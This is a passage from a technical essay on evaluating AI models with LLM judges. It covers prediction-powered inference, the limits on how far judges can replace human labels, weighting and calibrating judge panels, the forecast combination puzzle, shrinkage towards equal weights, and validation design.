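With λ at 1, the formula is the original one, and with λ at 0 it uses only the labels. The best λ moves towards 0 as the judge's separation shrinks towards 0, so a poor judge adds little information but also little noise. In the earlier example with 200 labels and 10,000 judged answers, the standard error would be about 2.2 points with the first judge and 2.7 with the second, compared with 2.8 from the labels alone.

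Fiedler also tried PPI++ on the exam questions. With Mistral as the judge, the method estimated that Gemma trailed by 0.9 points in mathematics, and the interval included the true value. In biology, the estimate had the right winner but overstated the lead at 14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7). The method is right on average over many random samples, so the overestimate may come from the particular answers in the labelled sample.

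The main drawback is that every new model needs its own labels. Most versions also assume that earlier results don't affect which answers or model pairs people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose the next pair.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such methods can save. With an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, the labels are worth at most this many times their number:

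1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If ρ² is 0.3, 200 labels plus the judge are as informative as 286 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues proved that no method that is right on average can do better when verdicts are pass-or-fail and labels are chosen at random.

They then proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, using the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

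Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them. In the most helpful case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 right ones, and the human labels are worth 1.8 times as many labels without a judge. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones, they are worth only 1.25 times as many. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time in both cases, so its rate of agreement doesn't determine how many labels it saves.

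Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU and MT-Bench. The savings factor was below two, and often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor remained below two for models of similar or greater ability.

The limit is looser when the judge is better than the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label worth up to four. A judge can be better when the model is weak or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

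The theorem also applies to a panel, because it doesn't depend on where the verdicts come from. Better weights reduce the need for labels only if they raise the correlation between the combined verdict and the human labels. For instance, raising ρ² from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the factor from 1.4 to 1.7. The regression in *Beyond Consensus* can estimate a new model's quality without any labels for that model, but it assumes that the judges' error rates carry over from other models.

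### Calibrating several judges together

Labels can also determine which judges belong on a panel and how much weight each gets. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) fitted weights for 38 judges on JudgeBench and 104 judges, mostly reward models, on RewardBench. Each test used half the comparisons for fitting and the other half for evaluation. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

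| Method | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.4 | 90.2 |
| All judges, weighted by accuracy | 70.7 | 91.0 |
| All judges, log-odds weights | 73.9 | 93.6 |
| Best ten judges, log-odds weights | 78.5 | 95.8 |
| Best three judges, log-odds weights | 80.3 | 95.7 |

Log-odds weights gained about 3.5 points over the majority vote on both benchmarks, but dropping the weaker judges gained more on JudgeBench. Log-odds weights don't account for shared errors, so a large group of similar, mediocre judges can still outvote a few good ones. JudgeBench has only 350 comparisons, so about 175 labels were enough to select judges usefully.

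Li's main conclusion is that users should keep weak judges if they want to know how likely each verdict is to be right. In theory, an extra judge can't worsen the best possible estimate when labels are unlimited. But the evidence for this conclusion is hard to trust. After calibration, the full JudgeBench panel had an average log loss of 0.016. A wrong verdict has a log loss of at least 0.69, so at most 2.3% of the verdicts could have been wrong. The same panel had been wrong 26% of the time before calibration, and rescaling its probabilities couldn't plausibly correct so many errors.

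Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, calibrated six judges separately instead of fitting them as one panel. Their method, Bridge, treats each judge's score as a distorted version of a human preference:

judge's score = *b* × human preference + leanings × features of the answer

The features can include length, formatting or tone. Bridge uses human labels to estimate *b* and the leanings, along with the cut-off points between one mark and the next. It can then convert a judge's score into the probability that a person would give each mark.

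Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the method to between 20 and 320 human labels, using Chatbot Arena votes and BigGen Bench answers that people had scored from 1 to 5. Averaged across the six judges, the calibrated verdicts were more accurate than the raw ones, and their probabilities were closer to how people voted. Most of the improvement didn't require any features. The six judges were biased in similar ways relative to people, so a plain average of their scores would keep much of the bias.

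### When the human labels are biased

Random mistakes by human labellers can distort a judge's measured error rates, especially when bad answers are rare. Suppose 924 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are valid, about the same share as in *Beyond Consensus*, and the experts wrongly mark 2% of the valid ones as invalid. Then 18 of the 94 pieces they call invalid are actually valid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 40% of invalid feedback would appear to reject only 33% of invalid feedback. Mistakes at this rate would make judges look more lenient than they are, but couldn't explain rejection rates as low as Jain and colleagues found.

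A different problem is that calibration copies any preference labellers share into the corrected scores. Maia Polo and colleagues found that, on both of their datasets, all six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did, although most corrections for length assume that judges like long answers too much. On Chatbot Arena, an increase of one standard deviation in length lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.54 on the log-odds scale, relative to human preferences, and GPT-4.1-nano's by 2.05. The judges also gave less credit than people for creativity and more for bold text.

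Matching these judges to human votes therefore means raising the scores of long answers, while AlpacaEval's correction removes credit for length. Maia Polo and colleagues think the two approaches adjust for length in different directions because theirs compares individual answers and AlpacaEval's compares whole models. Their data don't show which correction measures quality better. People may prefer long answers because they are more complete or look more impressive. On technical questions, the differences between judges and people weren't statistically significant, but the sample was smaller.

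Prediction-powered inference can't remove a preference that is already in the labels. If two models are equally good but people pass the wordier one 5 percentage points more often, the method will correctly estimate a 5-point lead in human approval. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around that estimate. Fitting panel weights to these labels would also give more weight to judges that share the labellers' preference.

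Expert labellers may help, but Jha found that experts often disagree with one another too. A more direct test would show people the same content at two lengths, as Xu and colleagues did with LLM judges, and measure how much length alone changes their choices. Xu and colleagues also allow a stronger LLM judge to supply the trusted comparisons for their check on whether to correct for length, at about 14 cents for 40 comparisons. This is far cheaper than hiring people, but corrections would then pass the check by matching the stronger judge's preferences, including any preference for length.

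## When fitted weights do worse than equal weights

Even with unbiased human labels, weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance. A judge that happens to do well on 60 labelled answers gets extra influence over the next 10,000, whether or not it is better than the others. Equal weights avoid this error because they aren't estimated, but they ignore real differences between judges. Fitted weights do better only when ignoring those differences would add more error than estimating them does.

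### Two equally noisy judges

Suppose two unbiased judges each have errors with a variance of 1. If the first judge's weight is *w* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

variance of the combined error = *w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*

Equal weights give the lowest variance for any correlation below 1. Suppose a small sample wrongly suggests variances of 1 and 1.3, and an analyst chooses the best weights for those figures.

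| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 0.57 and 0.43 | 0.82 and 0.18 |
| Variance with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Variance with fitted weights | 0.509 | 0.940 |
| Increase | 1.7% | 4.4% |

The same mistake does more harm when the judges' errors are correlated. If two judges share most of their errors, the second adds little information, so the formula gives most of the weight to whichever judge looks slightly better.

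Such mistakes are common. With 60 labelled answers and independent, normally distributed errors, two equally noisy judges would appear to differ in error variance by a factor of 1.3 or more almost a third of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, this would happen only about 9% of the time, because chance tends to make judges that share most of their errors look more or less noisy together. Mistakes of a given size do more harm when errors are correlated, but they are also less frequent, so fitting the weights adds about 1.7% to the variance of the combined score on average in both cases.

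If the judges' errors are independent and their true variances are 1 and 1.3, equal weights give a variance 1.7% above the lowest possible. Fitting weights to 60 labeled answers gives about the same excess on average, so with fewer labels equal weights would usually be the better choice. If the true variances are 1 and 4, equal weights give a variance 56% above the lowest possible, and fitted weights would do much better on average even with only ten labels.

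### Unit weights and the forecast combination puzzle

In *Unit Weighting Schemes for Decision Making*, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) compared regression weights with unit weights, which count every predictor equally once all are on the same scale and scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome. They showed that unit weights can predict new cases better when the sample is small and the predictors are correlated.

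*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) includes an example of predicting how professors would later rate their graduate students. Predictions using equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for regression weights on new cases. In a much larger sample of 861 patients, regression was better at telling neurosis from psychosis, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

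Economists found the same pattern when combining forecasts. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), studies had repeatedly found that simple averages beat sophisticated weights before Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that in Stock and Watson's own comparisons, the best weights were often those that adapted little or not at all to past data. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, still describes the simple average as hard to beat.

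Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed the puzzle to estimation error. If the best weights are close to equal, a plain average can beat weights estimated from data, as in the two-judge example. They also advised forecasters who fit weights to ignore the correlations between errors, because estimating them adds more noise. With nine equally noisy, independent judges and 60 labelled answers, weights based only on each judge's own variance would add about 3% to the variance of the combined error, while weights that also use the 36 estimated correlations would add about 16%. This extra noise may be why correlation-based weights were so unstable on Kohli's data.

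Claeskens and colleagues (2016) pointed out that estimated weights are random, so they can bias a combination of unbiased forecasts. Suppose judge A's error is +1 or −1 equally often and judge B is always right. With equal weights, the combined error is +0.5 or −0.5, which averages zero. If A gets a weight of 0.8 when its error is +1 and 0.2 when its error is −1, the combined error is +0.8 or −0.2, which averages +0.3. Weights and errors can become correlated this way when an analyst fits the weights on the same answers that the panel is scoring.

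Studies may also miss real improvements from fitted weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that when two combinations use the same forecasting models, uncertainty about those models can hide even large differences caused by the weights. So a test that finds no advantage for fitted weights is weak evidence that they have none.

The puzzle may apply less strongly to AI judges. Economic forecasters often have only a few dozen past results to learn from, while an AI panel can score thousands of answers in a day. AI judges can also differ more from one another than forecasters do. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, gave 93% of research proposals the same score.

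### How many items learned weights need

AGORA learns its weights from the judges' own scores, so it needs no labels, but it still needs enough items. Ahn measures accuracy as the squared correlation between the combined scores and true quality. With *N* items, the learned weights fall short of the best possible accuracy by about κ/*N*, where κ depends on the panel. The plain mean falls short by a fixed amount, Δ, however many items there are. Learned weights are therefore better on average when:

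*N* > κ / Δ

The right-hand side is the break-even size. It depends mainly on how much the judges vary in reliability, which Ahn measures as the standard deviation of their reliabilities divided by the average. When the variation is small:

Δ ≈ τ × variation²

Here τ depends only on the number of judges and their average reliability. Halving the variation cuts Δ to a quarter, so the panel needs four times as many items for fitted weights to do as well as equal weights.

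For five judges with reliabilities from 0.4 to 0.8, the variation is 0.24. The best possible weights reach an accuracy of 0.793 and the plain mean reaches 0.744, which gives a break-even size of about 27 items. *AGORA* also gives a formula for the chance that learned weights beat the mean on a given set of items. The table applies it to three panels with the same average reliability.

| Reliabilities of the five judges | Items for an even chance of beating the mean | Items for a 90% chance |
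|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 23 | 53 |
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 91 | 212 |
| 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 | 571 | 1,323 |

The formula slightly overestimates how often the learned weights beat the mean. It predicts 55% of datasets with 25 items and 99% with 100 items. When Ahn simulated the first panel 4,000 times, the figures were 47% and 96%.

In another simulation, which used rating scales, the learned weights did much better, beating the mean at least 93% of the time with only 25 items when the variation was 0.26 or more. The judges also differed in leniency and in how they used the scale, which probably widened the gap because AGORA models those differences and the plain mean does not.

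Real judges may vary less in reliability than the simulated ones. The correlations between the scores of AGORA's ten judges and human ratings imply a variation of 0.11 to 0.15 on the three benchmarks, although averaging across criteria may hide larger differences on individual criteria. With a variation of 0.12 and an average reliability of 0.6, a panel of five would need nearly 90 items for fitted weights to have an even chance of beating equal weights.

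That seems to conflict with AGORA's benchmark results, in which the learned weights beat the mean in at least 95% of panels with 50 items. But each panel's result is an average over 15 different sets of 50 items, so the learned weights could lose to the mean on a single set more often than those figures suggest.

An analyst can estimate the variation in the judges' reliabilities without labels by calculating each judge's average correlation with the other judges. In a panel of five, these averages vary about three-quarters as much as the reliabilities do. For the panel with reliabilities from 0.4 to 0.8, the averages vary by 0.18, and dividing by three-quarters gives the correct variation in reliability, 0.24. With few items, chance makes equally good judges look different, so this estimate tends to be too high.

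All of these calculations assume that the judges' errors are independent once quality is fixed. If they aren't, learned weights can be worse than equal weights however many items there are, because more items only make the estimates of the wrong weights more precise. Suppose three judges each have a reliability of 0.6, but two of them share errors, so their scores have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and 0.36 with the third judge's. A model that assumes independence treats the extra agreement as reliability and gives each of the two about five times the third judge's weight. The combined scores then have a correlation of 0.68 with true quality, compared with 0.74 for the plain mean.

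Ahn checked for this problem using panels that contained two models from the same family. AGORA still beat the mean in 96% of them on average. The check is not very informative, because Kohli found that judges from different developers shared errors almost as much as judges from the same developer.

### When the task or the model changes

Accurate weights can also go out of date. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how the economy behaves, among the likely reasons that fitted weights fail. For AI judges, a new model version or a new task can have the same effect.

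A judge's reliability sometimes carries over from one task to another. The same four judges (Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5) agreed best with people on each of AGORA's three benchmarks. The judges' rankings on any two benchmarks had a rank correlation of about 0.9, so weights learned on news summaries would have been a reasonable first guess for translations.

Judges can also become much less reliable on a harder task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

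Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was the best model, at 60%, and every other model's result was statistically compatible with guessing. The other models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Opus 5 was also newer than Fable 5, so giving the newest judge the most weight on this task could have made the panel worse.

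TASTE tested single judges, but its results show how a panel's fitted weights could go wrong. A judge that is right 95% of the time on ordinary chatbot comparisons gets a log-odds weight of 2.9. If its accuracy drops to 60% on research proposals, its weight there should be 0.41, or zero if it is only guessing.

Refitting the weights on TASTE itself would not help much. Each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the right weight for a judge that scores 60% could be anywhere from zero to 0.85.

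A judge's reliability can vary even within one benchmark. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave proposals too much credit for answering the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Weights learned from one kind of pair could therefore be badly wrong for the other, although 18 pairs are a small sample.

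Settings also affect accuracy. Fable 5's rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum. Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences helped only some of them. Baig and colleagues found that models often used the examples to form crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked, and weights that follow chance patterns in a small sample have the same weakness.

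A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used few tokens and had no web search. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and resources, and the models' relative reliability could change.

A model's skill at a related task doesn't show how reliable it is as a judge either. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts, needing less than half as much computing power to reach the same score. Leading models were far better at designing experiments than at predicting which proposal a researcher will prefer, though the two tasks seem closely related. The two studies tested different models, so part of the gap may come from progress between versions.

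### Limiting the damage

One safeguard is to shrink the fitted weights towards equal weights:

final weight = (1 − *s*) × equal weight + *s* × fitted weight

The extra variance grows with the square of the distance from the best weights. Setting *s* to 0.5, halfway between equal and fitted weights, therefore removes three-quarters of the extra variance if equal weights are best and keeps three-quarters of the benefit if the fitted weights are best. In the two-judge example with a correlation of 0.8, the halfway weights are 0.66 and 0.34, and they raise the variance by 1.1%, compared with 4.4% for the fitted weights.

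The best amount of shrinkage depends on how much the judges differ and how much data there is:

*s* = *B* / (*B* + *C*)

*B* is the extra variance from using equal weights, and *C* is the average extra variance from estimating the weights. If the true variances are 1 and 1.3 and the analyst has 60 labels, both are about 1.7%, so *s* is 0.5. The expected loss is then about 0.85%, half the loss from using either set of weights alone. With more labels, *C* shrinks and *s* approaches 1. Partial pooling treats pollsters' house effects the same way. The analyst doesn't know *B* exactly, so has to choose *s* by testing several values on data not used to fit the weights.

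Estimating fewer numbers also helps. According to *AGORA*'s theory, Dawid-Skene needs 3.6 times as many items on a three-point scale, and more than 70,000 times as many on a ten-point scale, to match the accuracy of a model that uses the order of the scale. These ratios apply to very large samples and exaggerate the difference at realistic sizes, but an analyst with a few hundred items should still avoid fitting a full confusion table to a ten-point scale. The most flexible correction in Sunkavalli's essay tests also did worst. Dropping the judge that agrees least with the others and averaging the rest, which requires only one decision, captured most of AGORA's gain over the plain mean on SummEval and WMT22, but less than a third of it on Topical-Chat.

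Fitted weights need to be tested on new data, and splitting the verdicts at random can give misleading results. In Baig and colleagues' data, one proposal appeared in 40 of 166 pairs before they limited how often a proposal could appear. If pairs with that proposal were in both the fitting and test data, a judge that happened to rate it correctly would look reliable in both. In their tests of examples, they avoided this problem by splitting the data by research question.

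The test should also include models that the analyst did not use for fitting, because Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Suppose ten models each answer the same 100 questions. The analyst could fit the weights to eight models' answers to 80 questions (640 answers), then test them on the other two models' answers to the remaining 20 questions (40 answers). If the analyst splits the models into five pairs and the questions into five sets of 20, repeating this for all 25 combinations tests every answer once.

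Choosing the amount of shrinkage, *s*, requires another split within the fitting data. The analyst might fit weights to six of the eight models and 60 of the 80 questions, then choose *s* using the other two models' answers to the other 20 questions. This is called nested validation, and it keeps the final test answers from influencing any choice. If the analyst instead tried many settings on the test answers and reported the best result, the weights would look better than they are.

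The held-out answers need human labels. AGORA's pairwise version chooses some of its settings by how well they predict held-out verdicts from the judges. This can prevent overfitting to noise, but a model that captures the judges' shared preference for formatting would also predict their verdicts well.

Fitted weights are worth using only if they beat a plain mean, or a majority vote for pass-or-fail verdicts, on the same held-out answers. Only the answers on which the two methods disagree affect the comparison, so if they disagree on 64 of 1,600 answers, people need to label only those 64. If the fitted weights are right on 40 of them and equal weights on 24, the fitted weights lead by two standard errors and are one percentage point more accurate overall. A split of 35 to 29 could easily be luck, and equal weights would remain the safer choice.
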